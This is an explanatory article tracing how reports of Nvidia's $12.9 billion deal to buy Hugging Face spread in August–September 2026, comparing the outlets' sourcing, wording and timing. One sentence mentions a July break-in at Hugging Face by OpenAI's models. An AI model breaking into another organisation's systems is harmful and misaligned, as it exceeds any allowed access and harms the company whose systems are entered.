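# How Nvidia's Agreement to Buy Hugging Face Became Public, August–September 2026

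## Who are Nvidia and Hugging Face, and how does a takeover become official?

Hugging Face is a New York company that runs the main website for sharing open AI models, which developers can download and run on their own computers. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion. Business Insider had reported on August 23 that Hugging Face was exploring a sale. On August 26, one report said Nvidia had agreed to buy the company, while another said the two were in talks but had not signed a contract. Neither company confirmed anything for a week, and at the start of September Bloomberg reported that they were still negotiating. Nvidia later told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the parties had signed their contract on September 2.

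A takeover goes through several steps, most of them in private, and journalists use the same few loose phrases to describe them all, so two reporters can describe the same negotiation differently without either being wrong.

### The two companies

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. They were first used for video games, but training and running an AI model takes much the same kind of arithmetic, and Nvidia now earns most of its revenue from AI hardware, according to Techzine's *Nvidia plans to acquire Hugging Face this week for nearly 13 billion*. In the quarter it reported on August 26, its sales doubled to $96.2 billion, according to The Information, a subscription technology news site. At that rate, the price of Hugging Face equals about twelve days of sales. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging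 Face deal* (2026) gave an analyst's estimate that seven companies bring in about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. Some big technology companies are also building their own chips, which Nolan (2026) connected with Hugging Face in a Fortune article, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*. People who download an open model usually run it on Nvidia's GPUs.

Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded Hugging Face in 2016, and its first product was a chatbot for teenagers. The company released a free software framework for building AI applications in 2018 and opened its present site, the Hub, in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly acquires AI project hosting platform Hugging Face for $12.9B* (2026). Journalists tend to compare the Hub to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Developers use the Hub to publish and download datasets and open-weight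 models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. Customers of closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, can use them only through a service, without access to the parameters. Most reports on the deal called both the models and the site "open source", though strictly that term requires more than downloadable parameters.

The most recent figures for the size of Hugging Face's site come from Nvidia, the buyer. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the blog post announcing the purchase, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang (2026) counted more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators who share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 200,000 companies that use the platform. Two SiliconANGLE articles from the same fortnight give different counts. The August 27 article lists 13 million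 developers and more than 2 million models, which may be older numbers. *AI model hub Hugging Face exploring sale at $13B valuation* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), published four days earlier, gives the same number of models as Huang but more than a million datasets, twice his figure.

Browsing and downloading open models is free. Hugging Face makes money by selling subscriptions, computing power, and private storage with extra security controls for companies that do not want to publish their work. One paid service, Inference Endpoints, lets a customer run a model on machines that Hugging Face sets up, and adds capacity automatically when requests increase. These services bring in roughly $150 million a year. Estrada (2026), in Fortune's newsletter for finance executives, put the purchase price at about 86 times revenue. Nvidia already had some inside knowledge of the business because it had invested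 in Hugging Face in 2023.

### From the first phone calls to the closing

A private company that wants to sell itself usually hires an investment bank, which confidentially asks possible buyers whether they are interested and at what price. Business Insider's August 23 report placed Hugging Face at this stage. Talks were early, and the report named no bidder. A price that circulates this early is closer to a hope or an opening position than to an offer. The process may also end without a sale. The Next Web's *Hugging Face explores a sale at a $13bn valuation* pointed out that companies that hire a bank this way often raise a new round of investment instead.

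If a buyer comes forward, it examines the company's accounts, contracts and legal risks while the two sides negotiate price and terms. Reporters call these talks "serious" or "advanced" when their sources do, but neither word has a fixed meaning. Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, a British chip designer, from the Japanese group SoftBank is a useful comparison because the outcome is known. ITPro's *Nvidia reportedly in talks to buy chip designer ARM for $32 billion* relayed a Bloomberg report that the companies were in advanced talks and hoped to finish within a few weeks. The sources were anonymous, as they were six years later in the reports about Hugging Face.

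The two sides may settle the main terms of a takeover, usually the price, while their lawyers are still drafting the contract. This is an agreement in principle. It may be a short letter or only a conversation between two chief executives, and it usually does not oblige either side to complete the sale. A definitive agreement is the signed, binding contract, which sets the price and the conditions the parties must meet before the company changes hands. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two agreements apart because the price can be the same in both, but the signing is the event that leaves a record for dating the deal.

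The announcement normally follows soon after. A buyer listed on a US stock exchange reports a significant contract to the SEC on Form 8-K, which listed companies use to disclose important events between their regular reports. Nvidia and SoftBank signed the Arm contract on September 13, 2020, and Nvidia filed its 8-K the next day. Hugging Face has no publicly traded shares, so Nvidia was responsible for the formal disclosure. Companies also publish a statement and make their executives available to the press. Huang and Delangue gave a joint television interview on the morning of their announcement, and CNBC's transcript is titled *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026).

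Even then the buyer does not own the company. Competition authorities, often in several countries, can examine a large takeover, and they may clear it, ask for changes or try to stop it. Once the parties have met all the conditions, the deal closes, which means the buyer pays and ownership passes. Nvidia's deal to buy Arm never closed. In a later 8-K, NVIDIA (2022) reported that it and SoftBank had ended their contract on February 8, 2022, almost seventeen months after signing it, because of regulatory difficulties. Estrada, citing Nvidia's SEC filing, reported that the Hugging Face deal was expected to close in the first half of 2027.

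News reports often blur these steps, and "has agreed to buy" can describe either a signed contract or an earlier agreement in principle. When Huang wrote on September 3 that Nvidia "has agreed to acquire" Hugging Face, a contract had been signed the day before. The Information had used almost the same words, "has agreed to buy", on August 26, a week before the signing, when there was at most an agreement in principle. Because the wording is so similar, a reader has to look for another detail, such as a mention of a signature or a filing. SiliconANGLE's August 27 article opened by saying that Nvidia "has reportedly bought" Hugging Face, which taken literally describes a closing that was still months away.

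### How to read an unnamed source

Before September 3, news of the deal came from unnamed sources. In a takeover, such sources may be executives, bankers, lawyers, investors or rival bidders. They are often well informed, but they also often have something to gain by talking to reporters. A seller's adviser, for example, may hope that a story about one interested buyer will attract another. Outlets describe their sources in stock phrases that protect identities, but the literal meaning of those phrases reveals a little about the sources.

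On August 26, The Information attributed its news to "a person with knowledge of the agreement", which means one person. Its reporters do distinguish between one source and several. *Salesforce Leads Financing of AI Startup at More Than $4 Billion Valuation*, a 2023 article by Victor and Efrati, credited "two people with knowledge of the situation" for news of an investment in Hugging Face, and the company later raised money at a $4.5 billion valuation. Amir Efrati was also one of the three reporters on the 2026 story. An article whose central claim rests on one person is a single-source report. It can be correct, and one person who has the draft contract is a better source than five who heard about it secondhand. But if that person has misunderstood something, or describes the deal as further along than it is, the article has no second account to check the first against.

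"People familiar with the matter" is vaguer than "knowledge of the agreement", which implies that an agreement exists. "The matter" could be a contract, a negotiation or a plan. The plural means at least two people, but its use at the top of an article doesn't mean that several people confirmed everything below it. In the opening of Bloomberg's early-September report, which OODA Loop's *Nvidia Nears $14 Billion Hugging Face Deal This Week* reproduced, several people said that the talks were advanced, that the total could reach about $14 billion and that there was no final agreement. Only one of them supplied the $12.9 billion price, the possible timing "as soon as this week" and the $1 billion retention program, meaning pay promised to employees who join the buyer.

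Most people who read about the deal in August will have read a relayed report, which repeats another outlet's finding and credits that outlet without confirming the finding independently. The Reuters item by Carlos Méndez is a good example. Its first sentence gives the claim, the outlet that made it, the day, and the fact that the outlet had cited one person. Nolan wrote that Fortune "could not independently verify the reports". Relayed reports add no evidence, so even if fifty sites credit The Information, the claim still rests on the one person it cited.

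Outlets that repeat a report can also slightly change how it describes its sources. TechSpot stayed close to the original, citing "one person with knowledge of the agreement". Jordan News' *Nvidia Nears $12.9B Hugging Face Acquisition* described the same person as "familiar with the negotiations", which suggests the two sides were still bargaining, while Nolan cited someone with knowledge of "the deal's successful conclusion". Outlets had made smaller changes to Business Insider's August 23 report. SiliconANGLE attributed it to people familiar with "the process", while *Hugging Face exploring sale valuing it at US13 billion Business Insider says*, the Reuters version carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, attributed it to people familiar with "the matter". When the exact claim is important, it helps to check the outlet that first made it.

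"Declined to comment" means that a company's spokesperson received the question and chose not to answer it. Bloomberg reported that both Nvidia and Hugging Face declined to comment. "Did not respond" means only that no answer had arrived when the article was published. Sometimes the time of day explains the lack of an answer. The Information published at 9:26 p.m. New York time, and Méndez noted that Reuters had asked for comment outside regular business hours. The news agency AFP, whose story TechCentral.ie carried, also got no immediate reply. Fortune reported that the companies had responded but did not include a response, so the word "not" was almost certainly left out by mistake.

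Neither phrase confirms or denies that talks are taking place. Companies commonly refuse to discuss takeover talks whether or not there are any, because if they truthfully denied talks once, people would take a later "no comment" as confirmation.

### Timeline

Times are in US Eastern Time, converted where the original used another zone.

- August 23: Business Insider reports that a bank is sounding out buyers for Hugging Face; SiliconANGLE has relayed it by 7:05 p.m.
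- August 26: Nvidia reports its quarterly results and holds its earnings call.
- August 26, evening: Business Insider reports talks with Nvidia at more than $13 billion, with nothing signed.
- August 26, 9:26 p.m.: The Information reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.
- August 27, 7:05 a.m.: Fortune publishes Nolan's article on the two reports.
- By September 2: Bloomberg reports advanced talks and a possible agreement that week.
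- September 2: Nvidia and Hugging Face sign the definitive agreement.
- September 3, between 6 and 9 a.m.: Huang and Delangue discuss the deal on CNBC.
- September 3, 7:59 a.m.: Nvidia publishes Huang's post announcing the purchase.

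## How did news of a possible sale first come out?

Business Insider first reported on Sunday, August 23, 2026, that Hugging Face was exploring a sale. The news was surprising because the company had turned down $500 million from Nvidia less than a year earlier, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had since said that it was close to making a profit on its own.

### Why a sale was surprising

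Hugging Face had last raised money in August 2023, when investors including Nvidia put in $235 million at a $4.5 billion valuation. Accounts of Nvidia's role differ. The Reuters item in The Standard listed Nvidia among the companies that led the round, along with Google and the business software company Salesforce. SiliconANGLE, The Next Web and Nolan named only Salesforce Ventures, Salesforce's investment arm, as the leader. That agrees with The Information's 2023 headline, so Reuters was probably using "led" loosely. SiliconANGLE and The Next Web listed Nvidia among the other participants, with Google, Amazon, Intel, Qualcomm and IBM, and TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) added AMD, which also makes GPUs.

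None of these companies can have gained much influence from the round. The $4.5 billion valuation included the new money, so the $235 million bought about 5% of Hugging Face, split among at least eight investors. Nvidia and Hugging Face began working together in 2023, connecting the site's models to DGX Cloud, Nvidia's service for renting computing power. But Hugging Face also works with AMD, Google and Amazon's cloud business, as TechSpot pointed out, and had reason to stay on good terms with all of them.

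In late 2025 Nvidia offered to invest $500 million in Hugging Face at a valuation of $7 billion, and Hugging Face refused. The investment would have bought roughly 7% of the company, a larger stake than all the 2023 investors had received together. It was also more money than Hugging Face had ever raised, according to OODA Loop's *Why AI start-up Hugging Face turned down a $500mn Nvidia deal*, which summarized the original Financial Times story. The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, dates that story to January 2026.

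Unnamed people familiar with the proposal disclosed the offer and its terms. Hugging Face declined to discuss the offer but told the newspaper that it did not want a single dominant investor who could sway its decisions. Nvidia declined to comment. Hugging Face had described a general policy on the record, and journalists connected that policy with its refusal of the offer. The Next Web's *Nvidia is reportedly in talks to buy Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (2026) made the connection firmly, calling the refusal "a governance objection rather than a haggle over price". That may be right, but Hugging Face did not say what it thought of the price, and by the following summer it was looking for nearly twice as much.

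Some later articles got the episode slightly wrong. Channel Insider's *Hugging Face Reportedly Fields Acquisition Interest at $13B* (2026) placed the refusal "earlier this year", which is when the news came out. The AFP story in TechCentral.ie described the $7 billion valuation as the basis for "initial negotiations" with Nvidia. This could suggest that takeover talks began in 2025, when Nvidia had only offered to buy a minority stake.

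Delangue's public statements also suggested that a sale was unlikely. He said that Hugging Face put "long-term sustainability" ahead of "short-term profits or fundraising maximization", and The Next Web wrote that selling to Nvidia would reverse these priorities so completely that readers should treat the reports with some care. On a podcast from the technology site TechCrunch, quoted by Channel Insider, he said that users trusted the company with their data and models and that "we have a long-term responsibility to them". He also said that Hugging Face had only recently begun to spend the money it raised in 2023.

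The available figures support him on the company's finances. According to SiliconANGLE, Delangue said at an Axios conference in November 2025 that Hugging Face still had about half of the roughly $400 million it had raised. The 2023 round had supplied $235 million of that total, so spending $200 million would have used up the roughly $165 million raised earlier and about $35 million of the 2023 money. With that much left, Hugging Face could wait, and The Next Web considered it to be in a good negotiating position.

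The founders seem to have talked publicly about cashing in only through a stock market listing, and not very seriously. In a CNBC interview from around the time of the 2023 funding round, which Newsio reposted, Delangue recalled that they used to joke about being the first company to go public with an emoji instead of ticker letters.

There were some signs in the other direction. At the same Axios conference, Delangue said that the industry was in an "LLM bubble" that might burst in 2026 (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). An owner who believes that has a reason to sell while prices are high, though Delangue is not known to have drawn that conclusion. On August 19, four days before the leak, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models, for a reported $7.5 billion. The Next Web also mentioned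 that Hugging Face had recently asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, and presented this as a search for help with costs. The request is weak evidence that the company was short of money, because it followed a break-in at Hugging Face in July by OpenAI's models, and a TechSpot headline described it as an alternative to suing.

### What Business Insider reported

Reuters reported that, according to Business Insider's sources, Hugging Face was exploring a sale that could value it at $13 billion or more and was working with a bank to gauge bidders' interest. SiliconANGLE added that the talks were early and that Business Insider's report named no bidder. Techzine's *Hugging Face considers sale at a valuation of 13 billion* stressed that the process was exploratory and no agreement had been signed. None of these articles named the bank. Hugging Face did not immediately respond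 to Reuters' request for comment, sent outside business hours, and The Next Web reported that neither the company nor its advisers had commented.

The phrase "or more" made $13 billion a minimum, but no bidder was known, so the figure was still only a hope. Other outlets dropped some of this uncertainty when they repeated it. Reuters wrote that a sale "could" value the company at that level, while Techzine wrote that it "would".

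Most early articles compared the price with Hugging Face's 2023 valuation of $4.5 billion, which it exceeded nearly threefold. The price was about 86% higher than the more recent $7 billion valuation in Nvidia's refused offer. The Financial Times had reported that offer seven months earlier, but Reuters, SiliconANGLE, The Next Web and Techzine left it out of their first articles. Channel Insider included it on August 25. After Business Insider and The Information named Nvidia as the buyer on August 26, the offer became a standard part of the coverage, and Nolan, TechSpot and AFP mentioned it the next day.

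Outlets also differed slightly in how they described the missing bidder. SiliconANGLE wrote that "no bidder was named in the report", referring to Business Insider's article. The Next Web wrote that "no bidder has been identified", which readers could take to mean that nobody had come forward yet, though that was probably untrue. AlternativeTo's *Nvidia reportedly in talks to buy open-source AI platform Hugging Face* (2026), which summarized the reports of August 26, said that the talks with Nvidia had taken place "in recent weeks". If so, they may well have started before August 23. Business Insider's sources may not have known about them, or may have withheld Nvidia's name.

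The news came out on Sunday, August 23. SiliconANGLE's first article, from that evening, attributes it to a Business Insider report published "today". Reuters also gave the day as Sunday, and Nolan wrote "over the weekend". On August 27, SiliconANGLE wrote that the news "first leaked on Monday", which would be August 24. That was a mistake, perhaps because many people first saw the story at the start of the working week. In Hong Kong, where The Standard is published, it was already Monday morning when SiliconANGLE's first article appeared.

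### Did Hugging Face look for buyers, or did buyers come to it?

Articles published between August 23 and 25 all relied on the same Business Insider report, but their wording suggests different answers to this question.

The phrase "exploring a sale", used in the Reuters item and SiliconANGLE's first article, describes something Hugging Face was doing, but it doesn't rule out that an unexpected offer prompted the company to start. Techzine's headline, "considers sale", is more tentative, since a company can consider a sale without contacting anyone.

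Two outlets described Hugging Face as making the first move, with its bank approaching buyers. SiliconANGLE wrote that the company had "brought in a bank to sound out potential buyers", and The Next Web wrote that it had "retained bankers to test the market". "Retained" also suggests a formal contract, which Reuters did not claim when it wrote that the company was "working with" a bank. Reuters did refer to "bidders", which could mean that some companies had already made offers, but bankers and journalists often use the word for any company that might make one.

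Channel Insider's article opened by saying that Hugging Face was "fielding acquisition interest", which implies that potential buyers had approached the company. The writer seems to have treated this as equivalent to "exploring a potential sale", the phrase used in the next paragraph, which suggests that Hugging Face was itself looking for a buyer.

The French technology site Begeek portrayed buyers as more active than other outlets did. Its *Les géants de l'IA se disputent Hugging Face* (2026), or "The giants of AI are fighting over Hugging Face", cited Business Insider's report that someone had approached Hugging Face about a sale, and added that the company did not seem to be in a hurry to sell. According to SiliconANGLE, Business Insider had named no bidders, so the headline's claim that several were competing was a guess, or at best an exaggeration.

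By August 27, outlets were commonly saying that buyers had approached Hugging Face, even when describing the original report. Nolan credited Business Insider with reporting that the company "was fielding takeover interest". SiliconANGLE wrote that Business Insider had revealed interest from "multiple prospective buyers", although its own article four days earlier had described a bank looking for buyers and mentioned none who had responded. Business Insider may have reported both the bank's search and the buyers' interest from the beginning, with each outlet choosing one of them.

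The two versions are compatible. A company that receives an unexpected approach often hires a bank to find other buyers, because competition raises the price and shows whether the first offer was fair. Later reports fit this sequence. CNBC, citing The Information, reported that the deal talks began after Hugging Face received acquisition interest from "another suitor". Delangue said on September 3 that Hugging Face had then approached Nvidia, according to The Daily Upside. Hugging Face therefore probably went to Nvidia after another company had approached it, but it is unclear from these accounts when the bank became involved.

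### When did Salesforce's name appear?

Salesforce was an obvious candidate for the other potential buyer, since its investment arm had led the 2023 round. The Next Web's first article listed it as a plausible buyer, along with Nvidia, Google, Amazon and IBM. The writer inferred the list from the fact that all five already owned shares in Hugging Face, and did not report that any of them had approached the company about a purchase.

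SiliconANGLE appears to have published the first article describing Salesforce as an actual suitor, time-stamped 4:14 p.m. Eastern Time on August 27. It wrote, "It’s believed the chipmaker joined the fray after Salesforce Inc. expressed takeover interest." SiliconANGLE did not say who believed this or cite another outlet for the claim.

That sentence places another company's interest before Nvidia's, as The Information's account does, so SiliconANGLE may have found Salesforce's name there. Or somebody may have read about an unnamed suitor and guessed Salesforce because of its earlier investment. It is still unclear who first named Salesforce. Even if the claim is correct, "expressed takeover interest" could describe anything from a phone call to an offer with a price.

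AlternativeTo wrote that Microsoft had reportedly met with Hugging Face and that those discussions were over. It did not make clear which outlet had found this out, and it did not mention Salesforce. Microsoft could have been the company that The Information called "another suitor", or a third company that the bank had contacted.

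## What did the two reports of August 26 say about Nvidia, and where did they conflict?

On the evening of Wednesday, August 26, two news outlets named Nvidia as the likely buyer. Business Insider, which had revealed the possible sale three days earlier, reported that Nvidia and Hugging Face had held serious talks but had not signed anything. The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to the purchase. Each outlet relied on one unnamed person, and neither company confirmed either account.

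### The Information: an agreement at $12.9 billion

*Nvidia Agrees to Buy Open Source Model Repository Hugging Face*, by Amir Efrati, Valida Pau and Phoebe Liu of The Information, opens by reporting that Nvidia "has agreed to buy" Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to "a person with knowledge of the agreement". The Information labeled the story an exclusive. Business Insider had probably reported the talks by then, so the exclusive part was the agreement and its exact price.

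That sentence doesn't make clear what kind of agreement the person meant. CNBC, TechSpot and The Next Web summarized the article without mentioning a signature.

The next sentence sounds more certain, as if the deal were sure to close. In it, the purchase "will put Nvidia in charge of a strategic asset" as developers of open models try to catch up with closed ones. Méndez, repeating the story for Reuters, wrote instead that a deal "would" give Nvidia control.

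The Information also reported that Hugging Face had annualized revenue of $150 million, the figure most later articles used. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. The Next Web added that the figure had been roughly $100 million only two months earlier. A 50% increase in two months is very fast, so the two figures may have been calculated differently. Hugging Face is private and does not have to publish its revenue. Whoever supplied the new figure, perhaps a bidder, an investor or an adviser, had probably seen the company's accounts or heard about them from someone who had. A different person may have described the agreement.

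### Business Insider: serious talks and no signature

TechSpot called Business Insider's report "less definitive". According to TechSpot's summary, the companies were in serious talks that valued Hugging Face at more than $13 billion, but they had not yet signed anything. Nolan and The Next Web both repeated the report's warning that the talks could still fall apart.

Business Insider's report was no more broadly sourced than the rival story. Open Source For You's *Nvidia Reportedly Targets $13B Hugging Face Acquisition* attributed the account to "a person familiar with the talks", who said that the discussions had taken place in recent weeks. TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to buy Hugging Face in $13 billion blockbuster AI deal* also mentioned a single unnamed source. CNBC's article credited Business Insider with "people familiar with the matter", but it was referring to the earlier story about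 the bank that was sounding out bidders.

Outlets used different tenses for the talks. AInauten's *Nvidia Discussed Buying AI Startup Hugging Face, Insider Says* put them in the past, which could mean that they had ended. ("Insider" here means Business Insider, though a reader could take it for a person inside one of the companies.) *Nvidia Bets Big on Open-Source AI With Hugging Face Deal*, in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, said the talks "remain ongoing". The present tense is probably closer to what Business Insider meant, since talks that have finished cannot "still fall apart".

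The price "above $13 billion" is almost the same as the "$13 billion or more" that Business Insider had given on August 23, before anyone had publicly named a bidder. Nvidia may have been discussing a sum in that range, or the source or the reporters may have carried over the value that Hugging Face had hoped for. The Information's more precise figure is what one would expect if the two sides had settled on a price, but it could also be an offer that Hugging Face was still considering.

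### Microsoft's reported contact

AlternativeTo claimed that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had met with Hugging Face but was no longer in talks. The claim apparently came from one of the two reports.

AlternativeTo's story more likely came from Business Insider than from the other report. Its headline said Nvidia was "in talks", as Business Insider had reported, and its text placed the talks "in recent weeks", a detail that Open Source For You credited to Business Insider. The other report, as CNBC summarized it, referred only to "another suitor".

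Microsoft's name is probably not a guess based on Hugging Face's list of shareholders, as Salesforce's could have been, because news articles did not name Microsoft among the investors in the 2023 funding round. The claim is modest, since it included no price or date, and a meeting may have been about a purchase, an investment or something else. A seller's adviser would not be eager to pass on this detail, because the departure of a large bidder weakens the seller's position. This is a small reason to think the information came from somewhere else, perhaps from Nvidia's side or Microsoft's.

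### Which report came first?

The Information's article is timestamped 6:26 p.m. Pacific (9:26 p.m. in New York). The publication's evening newsletter had gone out 85 minutes earlier under a headline about Nvidia's quarterly results and an essay by Bill Gates.

At that moment it was already Thursday, August 27, in much of the world: 2:26 a.m. in London, 3:26 a.m. in Paris and 9:26 a.m. in Hong Kong. The same report is therefore cited under two dates. Reuters and AFP used the American date and wrote "Wednesday". RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, published *Nvidia reportedly buying Hugging Face for US$12.9b* (2026) at 3:40 p.m. local time on August 27, a little over six hours after the original. Its text closely follows the AFP story that TechCentral.ie ran, but where AFP wrote that The Information "reported on Wednesday", RTHK wrote "has reported", so the only date on the page is August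 27.

Business Insider's report seems to have come out slightly earlier the same evening. The best evidence is Feedbagel's *Why Nvidia’s Acquisition of Hugging Face Would Reshape Open-Source AI*, a page that lists headlines about the deal and how many hours old each one is. The oldest, at 20 hours, was for a Reuters item, carried on three American radio stations' websites, that said Nvidia was in talks and credited Business Insider. The earliest headline with the $12.9 billion price, from the site Tech Startups, was 18 hours old. A 19-hour-old item from the newsletter Latent Space said that Nvidia "buys" the company for $13 billion, so it may already have drawn on the second report.

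These ages also give rough publication times. Tech Startups is very unlikely to have had the $12.9 billion figure before 9:26 p.m. Eastern Time. The Reuters item was one to three hours older, so it appeared no earlier than about 6:30 p.m. Business Insider must have published before Reuters, which repeated its story, but it is not clear how long before.

The ages do not quite prove the order, because they belong to articles that repeated the two reports. If Tech Startups took a couple of hours to write its article, Reuters could have picked up Business Insider's story after the report of an agreement was out. But a news agency would be less likely to write a headline about talks when it could already report an agreement, so Business Insider probably came first, as is usually assumed.

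### Where the accounts conflict

The table shows the two reports side by side. Business Insider's column relies on the outlets that summarized it.

| | The Information | Business Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Published (Eastern Time) | August 26, 9:26 p.m. | August 26, apparently earlier that evening |
| Main claim | Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face | Nvidia and Hugging Face have held serious talks |
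| Price | $12.9 billion | Above $13 billion |
| Stage of the deal | Agreed; kind of agreement not specified | Nothing signed; talks could still fall apart |
| Sources | One person "with knowledge of the agreement" | One person "familiar with the talks" |
| Other bidders | An unnamed suitor, whose interest came before the talks with Nvidia | Probably Microsoft, no longer in talks |

The most important difference between the reports is the stage of the deal, and whether they contradict each other depends on whether Business Insider reported no agreement or only no signed agreement. Nolan, TechSpot and The Next Web all wrote that, according to Business Insider, there was no *signed* agreement, which is compatible with an agreement in principle. TechRadar left the word out and wrote that the companies were "yet to reach an agreement", which would contradict the other report. Politis was in between,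 with no "final agreement". Three outlets are unlikely to have chosen the word "signed" independently, so Business Insider probably used it or something close to it. TechRadar is also less reliable here because it attributed the $12.9 billion price to Business Insider as well and seems to have confused the two stories.

The reports conflict if The Information's source meant that a contract had been signed, or if Business Insider's source meant that the main terms were still open. If The Information's source meant only that the price was settled, and Business Insider's source meant only that the contract was unsigned, both could have been right that evening.

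Both accounts could also have been accurate when the sources gave them. A reporter may speak to a source hours or even a day before publishing, and the companies could have settled the main terms in that time, leaving Business Insider's account slightly out of date when it was published. The two sources may also have had different roles in the deal. An executive who has agreed on a price may consider the deal done while a lawyer is still negotiating clauses.

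Taken literally, the reports conflict on price, since one gave $12.9 billion and the other more than $13 billion. But the gap could be under 1%, and the two sources may have been counting different things, because takeover prices can include or leave out various items. Even if they were counting the same things, a price can easily move that much in the last days of a negotiation.

The accounts of other bidders do not conflict. A rival's interest could have started the talks with Nvidia, as CNBC reported, citing The Information, and Microsoft could also have met with Hugging Face and then dropped out.

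An agreement in principle can still collapse, so Business Insider's warning that the talks could fall apart is also less of a contradiction than it looks. The two outlets differed more in how much they told readers about this risk. The opening of The Information's article gave no reason to think that the purchase might not happen.

Each report relied on one person, so counting sources cannot settle which is right. The same person could even have spoken to both outlets, in which case the reports would differ only in how they interpreted that person's account. CNBC's own source said that "acquisition [by Nvidia] has been part of ongoing and recent talks". This supports the point on which the two reports agreed, that Nvidia was discussing a purchase. The word "ongoing" fits Business Insider's account better, but it doesn't refute the other one, because lawyers continue to negotiate after their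 clients have agreed on a price. The source did not give a price or mention an agreement, and CNBC did not explain whether the person did not know or did not want to say.

### What The Information added afterwards

On August 27, Valida Pau, who covers deals for The Information, discussed the story with host Akash Pasricha on TITV, the site's weekday video program. The program normally starts at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, which would have been between fifteen and sixteen hours after the article appeared.

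The site described the purchase in two ways on the episode's page. The title, "Inside Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face Buy", implies that the purchase had already happened. The description below it refers to "Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion", and a company can have a plan without a contract or even a willing seller. The page links to the original article without any correction, and episode descriptions are not usually worded with legal precision, so the difference doesn't show that the site was backing away from its report. The description also doesn't mention a second source or a signature.

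The article's headline also exists in two versions. It describes Hugging Face as an "open source model repository" on the article's own page and as an "open source AI platform" on The Information's page of Nvidia coverage. The first version is probably older, because it appears in the article's web address, which a news site normally creates when it publishes the article. An editor may have changed the headline later, or the site may have used a different one for its list of articles. A post on the computer hardware forum HardForum, which Feedbagel shows as about an hour newer than the Tech Startups article, uses wording between the two, "Open Source Platform". If the poster copied the headline exactly, the editors were already revising it that night.

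"Repository" describes the free library of models, while "platform" also covers the paid services that Hugging Face runs on top of it, so the new wording makes the $12.9 billion price a little easier to understand. Both versions included the price and the words "Agrees to Buy".

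## How did other news organisations present the unconfirmed deal?

The Information's version spread further than Business Insider's, probably because two large news agencies picked it up. Other outlets buy agency stories and often print them unchanged under their own headlines. Méndez, writing for Reuters, and the AFP story in TechCentral.ie both relayed the agreement at $12.9 billion, and neither mentioned that another outlet had reported unsigned talks the same evening.

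Other news organisations began carrying the story overnight, before the American working day started. The Indian newspaper Business Standard published *Nvidia agrees to buy open source platform Hugging Face for $12.9 bn* (2026) at 12:17 a.m. Eastern Time on August 27, less than three hours after the original. Its summary line is almost word for word a sentence by Méndez, so it probably ran the Reuters text. Pakistan's The News International published *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (2026) at 3:15 a.m. RTHK published its version of the AFP story at 3:40, and Tech.eu published *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9BN, says report* (2026) at 4:28.

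Reuters first distributed an item saying that Nvidia was in talks to buy Hugging Face, and later Méndez's item, which said that Nvidia had agreed to buy it. Méndez's item doesn't mention the earlier one, so what readers learned from Reuters depended on which item they saw.

### Eight outlets compared

Technology and business sites had more time than the agencies, and some used it to compare the two reports. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face Bet* (2026) appeared on August 28, among the later articles. The table gives each outlet's headline wording, or the opening words for the two agencies, whose customers write their own headlines.

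| Outlet | Wording | Credited for the deal | Business Insider's rival report | Attempt to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters (Méndez) | "has agreed to buy" | The Information, one person | Not mentioned | Asked both companies; no immediate response |
| AFP (in TechCentral.ie) | "is set to buy" | The Information, one person | Not mentioned | Asked both companies; no immediate response |
| Fortune (Nolan) | "agrees to buy" | The Information, one person | Mentioned | "Could not independently verify"; asked both companies |
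| SiliconANGLE | "reportedly acquires" | The Information | Not mentioned, only the earlier story about a sale | None described |
| The Next Web | "reportedly in talks to buy" | Both outlets | Mentioned | No response from Nvidia |
| TechSpot | "closes in on" | The Information, one person | Mentioned | None described |
| TechRadar | "wants to buy" | Business Insider, one person | Its only named source | No response from either company |
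| TechRepublic | "Bet" (no verb) | The Information, one person | Used without naming it | None described |

Reuters and AFP each wrote that they had asked the companies for comment and received no answer. The Next Web and TechRadar also mentioned unanswered requests but did not specify who had made them. They may have contacted the companies themselves or repeated the line from an article they were summarizing.

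Headlines on the same facts ranged from "wants to buy" to "acquires". The Next Web's headline combined Business Insider's "in talks" with The Information's price of $12.9 billion, so it matched neither report, although the article kept the two reports separate. TechSpot's "closes in on" was a better compromise because it was consistent with both reports.

Nolan's article alone describes the deal at three different stages. In the headline on the page, Nvidia agrees to buy the company, and in the first sentence it is "buying" it. The title that Fortune supplied for search engines and browser tabs reads "nears $12.9 billion deal", and the summary with it refers to "advanced talks". An editor may have revised one headline but not the other. The headline on the page also ends with the word "reports", which suggests that several outlets had reported an agreement, when only The Information had.

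Many headlines ended with a label to show that the news was secondhand. Business Standard used "Report", Tech.eu used "says report", and Tom's Hardware used the more skeptical "report claims" in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, report claims*. The labels were accurate, but readers couldn't learn from them that the report relied on one person or that another outlet disagreed.

### Tracing the articles back

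Someone who collected thirteen articles about the deal at the end of August could have found out how much evidence they contained by following each article's credits back to an outlet that spoke to a source itself.

- Méndez credits The Information. Business Standard appears to have copied Méndez.
- TechCentral.ie and RTHK ran the AFP story, which credits The Information.
- Chronicle's *Nvidia closes in on Hugging Face acquisition* reposted a summary of a TechCrunch article, which relayed The Information.
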